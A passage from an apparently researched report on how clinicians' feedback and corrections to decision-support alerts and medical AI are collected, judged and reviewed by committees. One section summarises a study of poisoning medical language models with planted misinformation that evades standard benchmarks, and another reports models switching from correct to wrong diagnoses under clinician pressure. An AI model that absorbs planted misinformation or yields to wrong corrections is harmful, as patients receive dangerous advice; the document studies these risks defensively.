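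Comments and counts complement each other. A rule that has produced false alarms since its first day has a steady count, but Aaron and colleagues could find such rules because people complained about them. More than half of the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 collection dated from the rule's launch. If a rule has missed the same patients from the start, though, nobody complains and the count doesn't change, so someone has to test it with cases that should trigger the alert.

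Staff can also monitor the codes that rules depend on. One hospital had a rule that triggered reminders for yearly blood tests for patients on the epilepsy drug carbamazepine, but the rule didn't cover a new brand, Equetro. An analyst noticed a sudden drop in prescriptions for an older brand, found that doctors had switched to Equetro, and discovered that patients on it were getting no reminders.

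### Errors nobody recognises

Clinicians can leave an override comment only when they reject the advice, so the junior doctor who acted on the false carvedilol alert left none. Bad advice is more dangerous when clinicians believe it than when it annoys them, and it is also much less likely to show up in the comments.

Research on prescribing errors gives some idea of how much staff miss. *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work at two hospitals on errors that record software had made possible, such as choosing the wrong dose from a drop-down menu. Researchers found 493 such errors, of which hospital staff had already detected only 13%. Most faults in a diagnostic protocol aren't slips of this kind, so the figure doesn't apply to them directly, but they are similarly difficult to detect. Some of the 25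 staff Kinlay and colleagues interviewed at three Sydney hospitals pointed out that a nurse can find a prescribing error of this kind only by working out what the doctor had meant to prescribe.

The hospitals still relied mainly on frontline staff to find the errors. A pharmacist on the informatics team said that "you don't have anything that can alert you" and that the team could learn of problems only when clinicians reported them.

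Some failures at Penda became known through patient safety reports, which any staff member can file, often after a patient has been harmed. Staff filed 12 during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. In three of the seven, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course. One patient received a drug that was unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy. A clinician who doesn't know that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy has no reason to give the tool a thumbs-down for failing to mention it.

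In a fourth case, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts weren't reliably visible in the first weeks. Clinicians can't report on warnings they don't see, even when the language model produces the right ones.

### Clinicians who stop reporting

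Some faults are well known on the wards, but no one who could repair them ever hears about them. In 2016, Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users at Brigham often knew about malfunctions that safety leaders and software developers mostly didn't know about.

Clinicians may also type anything in the comment box just to get past the alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians gave no reason for 38% of them and typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%. Of the typed comments, 68% were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Nobody tracked individual clinicians to see whether they had once written proper comments and given up, but people who type "CCCC" presumably don't expect a reply. The teams at Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt try to answer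 everyone who sends feedback, partly because users appreciate knowing that somebody reads it.

Hospitals can learn from overrides even when nobody explains them. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of the overrides. Clinicians dismissed one alert, about checking the medicines a patient took at home, 299,523 times in six months, or 99% of the times it appeared. An expert panel traced the problem to the alert's design, which made it appear too early for doctors who opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished.

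But a high override rate doesn't prove that an alert is faulty. Of the eight alerts with consistently high rates, the panel thought four were there to meet regulatory or documentation requirements. At Penda, managers looked into why clinicians were ignoring so many red alerts and found that the alerts were generally good. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode an alert for high blood pressure in kidney disease 60% of the time. Some typed that they disagreed with the advice, but others were leaving the decision to another doctor.

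### What US certification rules require

Under a federal rule issued in January 2024, health-record software that includes decision support must, starting in January 2025, let users comment electronically on any decision support that runs on fixed rules in order to be certified. It must also let the hospital export each comment with the alert, the action taken, the user, the date and the place. These requirements don't extend to predictive models. Hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments, so the rule affects most of them.

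In December 2025 the government proposed removing or loosening many certification requirements, including parts of the one on decision support. A hospital should check the current text before assuming its vendor still has to provide the function. Even as issued, the rule applies to the software and doesn't require a hospital to have anyone read the comments.

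## Whether clinicians' corrections are right, and what wrong ones do to an AI system

A clinician can be right that the advice was wrong and still propose a bad correction, as the emergency doctor did with the D-dimer cut-off.

Real systems contain fixes like this. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes prescribing software that an organisation had set not to warn about duplicate treatment if the patient took the two drugs by different routes. The setting makes sense for a patient who has both ketoconazole tablets and ketoconazole shampoo, and a doctor could reasonably complain about a warning in that case. But it also stopped the software from warning about patients on both an oral and an injected anticoagulant, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

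Research has mostly measured how often clinicians are right to reject the software's advice, rather than whether the corrections they propose are sound.

### How often clinicians are right to reject the advice

The largest body of evidence concerns prescribing alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that reviewers had judged anywhere from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. For alerts about drug interactions alone, the range was 0% to 95%. (For alerts about kidney function, the review gives 27% to 87.5%, although one of the studies it lists found 12%.)

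Much of this spread probably comes from the alerts rather than the doctors. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, examined 382 alerts in a Korean emergency department. Reviewers approved of the doctors' responses to 353 of them, but this is weak evidence of good judgement. Only 28 alerts were relevant to the patient, so a doctor who ignored every alert would have been right about 354. The doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

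The effect of alert quality can be written as a formula:

share of overrides that are right = (1 − p)b / ((1 − p)b + pa),

where p is the share of alerts that are relevant, a is the share of relevant alerts that doctors override, and b is the share of irrelevant alerts that they override. In the Korean sample p was 0.07, a was 0.54 and b was 0.96, so about 96% of overrides were right. If half the alerts had been relevant and the doctors had behaved in exactly the same way, the figure would have been 64%. With nine relevant alerts in ten, it would have been 17%. (Park and colleagues deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general are probably better than these.)

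The studies also used different standards. Each team in the review wrote its own criteria, under which "will monitor" often counted as a good reason to override. Reviewers applying the same criteria can disagree too. Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is what guessing would produce) was 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Park and colleagues reported only 0.28 for the doctors' responses, although this measure tends to be low when nearly all cases get the same verdict.

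Even a justified override may not mean that the alert needs correcting. Pharmacists at the two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reviewed 307 overrides. They judged that 246 of the alerts had appeared as designed and that 244 of the overrides were appropriate, so in at least 183 cases the alert worked properly and the doctor was still right to override it. A hospital that counted each such override as a fault in the alert would soon be removing alerts that work. The pharmacists judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate when the alert warned about a newly recorded drug allergy.

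### When clinicians disagree with diagnostic AI

Results for AI that reads medical images vary just as widely. In Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a senior radiologist reviewed 546 scans on which the AI and the radiologist's report differed, and agreed with the report on all but two. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* covers children with a rare disease that makes bones brittle. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, studied ordinary emergency X-rays. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* separates readers by experience. In Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images alone, then again three months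 later with the AI's answer on the screen.

| Task | Who disagreed with the AI | How often they were right |
|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules on CT | Radiologists in routine work | 544 of 546 (99.6%) |
| Fractures in children with brittle bones | At least five of seven radiologists | 76 of 86 (88%) |
| Fractures in emergency patients | Radiologists free to use the AI or not | 68 of 144 (47%) |
| Mammograms | Consultants | 145 of 319 (45%) |
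| Mammograms | Junior residents | 278 of 838 (33%) |
| Middle-ear disease | Specialists and trainees who had seen the AI's answer and rejected it | 33 of 104 (32%) |

The 99.6% is surely too high, because the senior radiologist could see the original report when deciding who was right. The figure for ear disease reflects an AI that was right about 95 of the 100 images, which left few mistakes to catch. Yi and colleagues had also kept only images on which two experts already agreed. Some of the emergency radiologists may never have looked at the AI's output, so they may not have deliberately rejected it every time they disagreed with it.

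Clinicians can be very good at dismissing false alarms. The AI services in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* wrongly reported a brain haemorrhage on 293 scans. Radiologists who could see those results made the same kind of mistake on four. They also missed fewer haemorrhages, 12 compared with the AI's 45.

Senior clinicians do not always handle AI advice better. Consultants did better than junior residents on mammograms. However, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of early changes in the gullet, reports that experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis after the AI had agreed with it. Overall, examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

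Clinicians also accept advice they should reject. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics, where the model made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians fully or partly followed them in 59% of those cases, although follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

The chance that a correction is right depends heavily on how good the software already is. As the software improves, a larger share of the corrections it receives will be mistaken, even if the clinicians remain just as skilled.

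### What misleading input does in one conversation

Clinicians can correct a language model in mid-conversation simply by telling it what they think. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how models respond when the clinician's reasoning is good and when it is bad. They used 61 Case Records from the New England Journal of Medicine, difficult hospital cases that the journal publishes with a discussion by experts, and gave the models only the opening description of the patient. They tested 21 configurations of 8 models, which differed mainly in how much reasoning a model did before answering. Each configuration worked on every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

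- alone, with only the description;
- after expert reasoning, which consisted of a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one, and sensible next steps;
- after misleading reasoning, which consisted of the same list without the right diagnosis, and three to six next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest.

Whenever there was input from a clinician, the prompt told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

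Expert reasoning raised the share of runs in which the model listed the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every configuration improved. Some of this gain was copying, since the answer was on the list the models had been given. The share of runs in which a model named at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. Lopez and colleagues couldn't separate the copying from any real improvement in reasoning.

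Misleading reasoning lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and the loss was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting was effectively unchanged, gaining 0.2. More reasoning reduced the loss for some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with reasoning off but only 1.7 to 4.4 on its higher settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern.

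The misleading clinician in this test only left out the right answer. In another test, the clinician argued against the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one every time, but it also switched from a right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning switched less often in both cases, accepting about 27% of correct arguments and 6% or 7% of wrong ones. Models that readily accepted good corrections also tended to accept bad ones. Giving reasons didn't always make a wrong argument more persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 43% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 74% when the clinician only asserted the alternative.

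Lopez and colleagues also counted how many of the misleading next steps turned up in the models' own recommendations. Clinicians had graded each step by the worst harm it might do, using World Health Organization categories. These are averages across the 21 configurations:

| Potential harm | Steps repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Steps repeated in more than half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
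| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The right-hand column shows what would remain if software ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in most runs. This filter is attractive because nobody has to retrain the model or know in advance which advice is dangerous. It does cost 20 times the computing, and it threw out about a fifth of the experts' helpful steps. It also worked badly for the two most compliant models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which still repeated about 30% of the potentially fatal steps in most runs. (The percentages imply that there were only 27 such steps, so the figures in the bottom row are rough.)

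A simpler safeguard is to begin the clinician's input with a statement of low confidence. In the three models Lopez and colleagues tried, this restored most of the lost accuracy and kept the benefit of expert input. But one of the prompts they tested raised the share of potentially fatal steps that GPT-5 repeated at least once, from 40.7% to 51.9%.

Misleading input is common enough to worry about. The researchers also had 92 sets of reasoning that 28 real clinicians had written about six other cases. In 25 of them, the clinician missed the right diagnosis and omitted steps needed to reach it.

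All of this happened within single conversations, and the models carried nothing over from one run to the next, so the experiment can't show how much damage a saved wrong correction would do. If a clinic added the same mistaken reasoning to the model's standing instructions, it might see a similar loss for every later patient with that problem. The loss might also be larger, since the model might treat an instruction as more authoritative than a colleague's opinion.

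### How a stored correction spreads

Several rules often use the same list, so a wrong correction to the list can affect rules that the person making it has never heard of. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes a tool that searched for older adults on several blood pressure drugs, to invite them into a trial. The tool reused an existing list that included minoxidil, an old blood pressure drug that most people now use as a hair treatment, so it picked out people who were treating hair loss.

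A list can also become wrong without anyone editing it. One organisation had defined its list of stop-smoking drugs by ingredient, and varenicline was one of those ingredients. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes went on sale in 2021, the list automatically included it. The software then stopped prompting doctors to offer treatment to smokers who used the spray. One of the researchers found the fault only because they saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thought to check the list.

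A wrong document in a retrieval system has less predictable effects. It does harm only when the search selects it, so two doctors who word the same question differently may get different advice, and a reviewer who tries one wording may see nothing wrong. If the assistant cites the document, the advice also looks well supported. Deleting the document doesn't remove the error from any notes that doctors based on it, so an assistant that also searches patients' records, like the one at the European university hospital described earlier, could pick it up again.

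A wrong correction is hardest to trace when it has been used as a training example. It changes the model's weights slightly, as do thousands of other examples, so nobody can list the patients whose advice it has altered. Deleting it from the data afterwards doesn't change the model. The developer has to train again without it, starting from a version that wasn't trained on it, and also retrain any later model built on the faulty one.

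In each case, the number of patients affected is roughly the number who meet the rule's conditions each week multiplied by the weeks until somebody notices the fault. Suppose a faulty rule applies to 40 patients a week. If it causes obvious false alarms and staff fix it within two weeks, it affects 80 people. If it silences a warning and lasts as long as the amiodarone fault that Wright and colleagues investigated, which went unnoticed for over three years, it affects nearly 7,000.

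### Wrong labels and planted text

Developers usually turn corrections into training data by changing the label on a case, for example from "clear" to "collapsed lung". A model can tolerate some labels that are wrong at random. Suppose a share e of all labels, randomly chosen, are the wrong way round. With enough data, a model that would otherwise have learned a risk of r learns

learned risk = e + (1 − 2e) × r.

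If 5% of labels are wrong, a patient whose true risk is 2% appears to have a risk of 6.8%, and one whose true risk is 80% appears to have a risk of 77%. The model still ranks patients in the right order, so the developer can correct much of the error by adjusting the predicted risks or the cut-off.

Consistent mistakes are worse than random ones. If radiologists overlook half the collapsed lungs on bedside X-rays, the model will learn to estimate half the true risk for patients X-rayed at the bedside. It will estimate a 10% risk as 5%, which may be too low to set off an alert. Testing won't reveal the problem if the same radiologists labelled the test set.

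Breast screening shows how careful experts can produce labels like these. In the NHS, two people read each mammogram, and a further review called arbitration settles disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replayed the screening of 45,602 women with Google's AI in place of the second reader, and had pairs of readers arbitrate. The arbitrators spared about 3,900 women without cancer an unnecessary recall, but they also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. Doctors had found 13 of these cancers at the original screening, 28 through symptoms before the next screen, and 52 at the next screen three years later.

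Retraining the AI on the arbitrators' decisions would have taught it that all 93 mammograms were normal. The AI was also partly wrong, since it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases the researchers could check. Waiting for the outcomes would have given better labels but taken more than three years.

If the ear study's developers had stored the 104 rejections as corrections, they would have produced even worse training data, because they would have added 33 right labels and 71 wrong ones. Asking a second expert to confirm each correction should help, although experts often differ. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, two clinicians independently graded 114 of the misleading steps and agreed on 78%. Keeping only the cases on which experts agree, as Yi and colleagues did, gives cleaner labels but leaves out difficult cases, where the model most needs training.

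Somebody might also plant false material on purpose. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, trained models on text that they had partly replaced with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the text was enough to make a model produce more harmful medical statements. The contaminated models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital that relied on those scores would have had no warning. Checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships caught about 92% of the harmful content.

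That experiment concerned text gathered from the open internet. Far fewer people can write to a hospital's correction system, and their names are attached to what they write. But a set of corrections may contain only a few hundred examples, so one person with a login could supply much more than 0.001% of them. Hospitals can limit how many corrections take effect without a second person's agreement, and keep a record of who supplied each example so that they can remove a contributor's whole batch.

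### Honest bias

Clinicians probably make most wrong corrections in good faith. One cause is local habit. Warren and colleagues studied two screening centres, one that sent only disagreements to arbitration and another that sent every recall. Readers at the second centre knew that someone would check each recall, and 11.2% of the women without cancer there had at least one of their two readers recommend recall, compared with 6.4% at the first. After arbitration, the centres' recall rates were almost the same. If a developer had trained a model on the second centre's readings from before arbitration, the model would have learned the higher recall rate, and a hospital without arbitrators to correct it might have installed it.

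Money can bias honest people. The Practice Fusion case involved payments from a drug company, but a specialist who helped to develop a blood test will notice every patient it would have helped without being paid to. Each correction the specialist submits may be accurate. The bias comes from the patients the specialist doesn't report, such as those in whom the test gave a false positive, and a reviewer who checks only the submitted charts won't find it.

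A memorable recent case can have a similar effect. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, studied US emergency doctors who had just had a patient with a pulmonary embolism. Over the next ten days, they tested other breathless patients for pulmonary embolism about 15% more often than before, then returned to their usual rate. If one of them had lowered the testing cut-off in a shared protocol during those ten days, the extra testing would have continued for later patients.

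## Whether expert review catches bad changes, and what the delay costs

A committee that met monthly would probably have stopped an emergency doctor from lowering a shared cut-off in the ten days after seeing a clot, if only by making the doctor wait. Hardly anyone has measured whether committees catch wrong changes in general, so that is much harder to judge.

### What hospitals have measured

*Optimizing clinical decision support alerts in electronic medical records* (Van Dort, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reviewed papers from January 2010 to April 2020 on how hospitals choose and revise their alerts. It found only eight, seven of them about medication alerts. Every paper described a multidisciplinary committee, often alongside other methods such as clinician feedback or a dashboard of alert counts. Six of the papers evaluated the changes, and five of those reported fewer alerts.

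A lower alert count is weak evidence of good judgement, since a hospital that deleted alerts at random would also have fewer of them. To find out whether review catches bad changes, researchers would have to follow similar proposals with and without review, then count how many bad changes were adopted and how many patients were harmed. That comparison isn't possible from these papers, because they all describe hospitals with committees. Van Dort and colleagues also couldn't compare one strategy with another.

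One group of hospitals and clinics in Singapore did look for harm. *Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records*, by Ng, Kansal and colleagues, compares 2018 with 2021, before and after a committee revised seven alerts and began vetting new ones. Interruptive alerts fell from about 297,000 a month to 120,000, even though the number of different alerts rose from 54 to 360. The team also found that an allergy alert had wrongly left out dentists, a silent fault of the kind clinicians rarely report.

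One of the seven alerts reminded doctors to remove urinary catheters, which can cause infections if they stay in too long. The hospital dropped it after infection specialists advised that teaching would work better. Catheter infections then rose from 3.39 to 4.26 per 1,000 catheter days in intensive care, and from 2.68 to 3.57 in the community hospital. Neither rise was statistically significant, and the safety officers knew of no serious incident that the changes had contributed to. Ng and colleagues conclude that the cut in alerts wasn't associated with worse outcomes. But rises of about a quarter and a third aren't reassuring, and the pandemic began between the two years, so we can't tell from these figures whether dropping the reminder was a mistake.

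(The paper also reports that the share of alerts clinicians acted on rose from 8% to 55%. The 8% is hard to square with its other figures. The seven alerts made up about four-fifths of the 2018 total, and clinicians acted on about a third of those, which alone would give an overall share of 26%.)

Committees also approve bad alerts. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes one that had gone through a phased committee process at an organisation with well-established governance. The alert appeared 1,866 times in five days, clinicians dismissed it 91% of the time, and the organisation removed it within ten days. A later analysis attributed the failure to gaps in user involvement, testing, committee review and monitoring.

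That alert fired often enough that people complained. Al Wahsh and colleagues report that Mayo Clinic's panel of more than thirty experts was unfamiliar with the infection-precautions alert described earlier, although it was one of three whose overrides were rising sharply. A hospital can evidently keep a rule after the committee has forgotten the reason for it.

### How far experts agree

Direct evidence is scarce, so the next best guide is studies in which several experts judge the same case. When two experts disagree, either one is wrong or the question has no single answer, and a committee of such experts will run into both problems.

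Experts agree much more about what a patient has than about what to do. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, five experts assessed 20 cases of people with diabetes who might develop foot ulcers. All five chose the same risk category in every case, but they agreed unanimously on which of four levels of referral to choose in only 11 cases, and split three to two in five. After the group settled its differences and fixed a scoring key, two blinded reviewers used the key to judge 100 answers from language models and agreed on the referral every time. Scoring against a key is an easier task, but the contrast suggests that much of the earlier disagreement was about policy. A committee can settle the policy once, write it down and apply it to later corrections.

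Many disagreements also don't matter to the patient. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* reports that two experts agreed directly on 326 of 500 items about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and an adjudicator settled another 143. In three-quarters of those 143, the two answers were interchangeable or differed in clinically insignificant ways, and only 12 were clinically significant disagreements. A committee could save a good deal of time by first asking whether the disputed point would change anyone's care.

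Finding other people's errors seems harder. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, twelve radiologists searched emergency reports for mistakes. Agreement beyond chance between pairs of them ranged from 0.02 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect. Two senior radiologists in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* agreed more closely, scoring 0.78 at one hospital and 0.85 at another. At the first hospital they gave the same verdict on 98% of reports, but mainly because most reports had no errors. Of the reports that either radiologist marked as faulty, both marked only about two-thirds. A committee's votes may likewise be nearly unanimous just because many of the proposals it receives are easy to judge.

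The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of experts. The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026) gives error rates from 0.1% to 10% in pathology, depending on the type of case and the method of review. *The value of a specialized second-opinion pathological diagnosis* covers mouth and jaw lesions sent to a specialist for a second opinion. The specialist's diagnosis would have changed the patient's management or prognosis in 59 of 138 cases (43%). The rate in ordinary work should be lower, but a proposed protocol change may well concern the kind of case that people send to specialists.

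When pathologists often disagree, the College suggests holding consensus conferences, studying a shared set of reference slides and using fewer grades, with cutoffs where the difference affects care. A protocol committee could similarly practise on old corrections whose outcomes it knows, and vote "adopt" or "don't adopt" instead of scoring each proposal from one to ten.

### Independent votes, blinding and another reader

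The College says that the ideal second reviewer is independent, has at least as much expertise as the original pathologist, and works before the diagnosis is final. Independence matters because people find it hard to ignore an answer they have already seen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers.

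A committee member who reads a proposal stating "the software's diagnosis was pneumonia, but it should be embolism" is in a similar position. The member could instead review only the patient's findings and write down a diagnosis before seeing the software's or the proposed correction.

Writing down an answer isn't enough if people then abandon it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The AI's accuracy fell steadily, from 90% on the first ten recordings to zero on the last ten. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it.

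Their unaided answers stayed about as good, but their revised answers got worse as the AI did. In the last ten recordings, 52% of their final answers were correct, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. The researchers suspect that people doubted themselves rather than the AI because they had heard it was 96% accurate. This suggests that a committee should count the votes members cast before discussion and ask anyone who changes a vote to explain why.

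Blinding means hiding information that might sway a reviewer, such as who proposed the change or which of two answers is the official one. It also lets reviewers discover when the official answer is doubtful. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, blinded doctors checked 181 of an AI system's diagnoses, and in 4.4% of cases they judged the AI's answer valid even though it disagreed with the patient's record. The official answer can still be useful as a tiebreaker. In *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system*, researchers compared diagnoses that pathologists had made on a screen and under a microscope, and consulted the original diagnosis only to break ties.

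Two independent reviewers will sometimes disagree, so someone has to decide between them. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, a third pathologist independently reads the skin biopsy slide when the first two disagree. The diagnosis is the category that two of the three chose, or the middle category if all three differ.

For a yes-or-no question, the value of this rule is easy to calculate. If each reader is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, then

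chance that the final answer is right = q² × (3 − 2q).

Readers who are each right 80% of the time reach 90% together. In *External quality assessment (EQA) program*, a study of breast cancer tests at 41 Chinese centres, second opinions similarly raised agreement with the reference answer from 81% to 91%, although the centres may have combined their opinions differently. Voting can't correct a mistake that most experts share. If each reader has only a 40% chance of being right on a question, by the same formula the final answer is right only 35% of the time.

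A language model could be one of the readers, but the results so far are mixed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, two audiologists agreed on 44 of 50 items about whether an answer contained a critical error. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, caught only 3 of the 12 critical errors they settled on. Yet Qwen3 did better than senior radiologists at finding and classifying errors in the radiology reports mentioned above. The easiest way to find out how a current model would do is to test it on old corrections, including some known to be wrong, before relying on it.

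### Whether one clinician's approval is a safeguard

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop*, published in The BMJ, that a single clinician who approves each change, or each piece of advice, with a click can't serve as a failsafe. Some hospitals may be tempted to use this arrangement instead of a committee. The paper describes a specialist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when the AI calls it highly suspicious. Agreeing with the AI could lead to needless care, but overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the AI was right. They say the developer has handed responsibility for the system's safety to somebody who already has too little time.

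*Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a Lancet viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues that goes further, calling such oversight symbolic. They want to move liability to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and to give communities the authority to suspend harmful tools.

Experiments support the worry that clinicians miss errors. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026) reports that junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical text from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. Ashoo also describes a randomised trial in which doctors with 20 hours of AI training were 76% accurate when some of the model's advice was wrong, compared with 90% for the control group.

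Defenders of oversight mostly accept these findings and want to improve the conditions for it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four requirements: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. These are sensible but may not be sufficient. The participants in the heart-sound study could replay each recording as often as they liked and were free to overrule the AI, but they didn't know it was failing. They couldn't have learned that from one recording, however long they spent on it. Someone with figures on many patients would have had a better chance of noticing.

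Two doctors, Parsons and Rodman, defend the clinician's role by arguing that even if AI matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome (reported in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). That is a good reason to have a named person answer for a treatment decision, but it isn't evidence that the person will notice when the advice is wrong.

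Most of this research concerns one clinician reviewing advice about one patient, so it applies only partly to a committee, which can pull records and test a correction on stored cases. It applies almost directly if software drafts the correction and a busy expert merely approves it. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, favours letting well-tested products work alone while people audit a sample of the results, though Hardian Health's clients include companies that sell such products.

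### An illustration: one hundred corrections

The figures in this example are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Clinicians submit 100 corrections, of which 80 are right. A reviewer approves 90% of the right ones and 15% of the wrong ones. The hospital therefore adopts 72 right corrections and 3 wrong ones, so 4% of the 75 changes are wrong. Without review, it would have adopted all 100, and 20% would have been wrong.

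The reviewer has also turned down 8 good corrections. Adding a colleague who must also approve makes this worse, while using the skin-biopsy rule, with another reader only when two disagree, improves both figures. (The table assumes that all the reviewers are equally good and make their mistakes independently.)

| Who reviews | Right corrections adopted | Wrong corrections adopted | Right corrections refused |
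|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 72 | 3 | 8 |
| Two reviewers, who must both approve | 65 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Two reviewers, plus another if they disagree | 78 | 1.2 | 2 |

The extra reader would have to look at only about 20 of the 100 corrections, so this improvement takes little work. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because reviewers who trained together tend to miss the same errors.

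The benefit of review depends heavily on how well the reviewer spots wrong corrections. If the reviewer caught only 15.8% of them, as the junior clinicians did with false statements, 19% of the adopted changes would be wrong, and the hospital would have gained almost nothing from the review. The quality of the proposals matters too. In the study described earlier, ear specialists and trainees who rejected a good AI's diagnosis were right about 32% of the time. If only 32% of proposed corrections were right, about 26% of the changes adopted by the reviewer in this example would be wrong.

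### What the delay costs

Review also keeps good corrections from patients while they wait. Whether it is worth the wait depends on a few quantities:

- p is the chance that a correction is right;
- B is the benefit per day of a right correction, and H is the harm per day of a wrong one;
- T is the number of days before someone reverses a wrong correction;
- s is the share of wrong corrections that reviewers catch, and f is the share of right ones that they refuse;
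- D is the number of days that review takes, and L is the number of days that a wrongly refused correction stays out.

A wrong correction does harm of H × T in total, and review prevents it only if the reviewers catch the mistake. A right correction arrives D days late if they pass it and L days late if they refuse it. So, on average, review pays when

(1 − p) × s × H × T > p × B × [(1 − f) × D + f × L].

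For the same reviewer as before, p = 0.8, s = 0.85 and f = 0.1. Suppose review takes 30 days, a refused correction stays out for a year, and a wrong correction that is released stays in use for 60 days before someone reverses it. With B set at 1, the right side is 0.8 × (27 + 36.5) = 50.8. If a wrong correction does ten times as much harm per day as a right one does good, the left side is 102 and review is clearly worthwhile. If it does only three times as much, the left side is 30.6 and the hospital would do better to release the change at once. The break-even ratio of daily harm to daily benefit is about five.

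More than half of the harm in this example comes from refusing good corrections rather than from the 30-day wait. If clinicians could appeal, and the hospital adopted wrongly refused corrections after 90 days instead of 365, the harm would fall from 50.8 to 28.8. Cutting the review time from 30 days to one, without an appeal, would reduce it to 29.9. Committees that want to reduce the harm from delay should perhaps focus more on what happens to the proposals they turn down than on how often they meet.

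The formula leaves out the reviewers' own time, and a one-hour meeting of a panel the size of Mayo Clinic's takes more than thirty person-hours. It also relies on averages, and a hospital may reasonably refuse to accept a small chance of killing someone in exchange for many small conveniences, even if the average benefit outweighs the average harm.

Hospitals seldom publish how many days pass between a clinician's report and a repair, which is the most useful figure here. Meeting schedules give some idea. Mayo Clinic's panel meets "bimonthly", which could mean twice a month or every two months, and its governance runs in quarterly cycles. If D is 90 days, roughly the gap between NHS Pathways releases, the loss in the example rises to 94, and review is barely worthwhile even when wrong changes are ten times as harmful as right ones are helpful.

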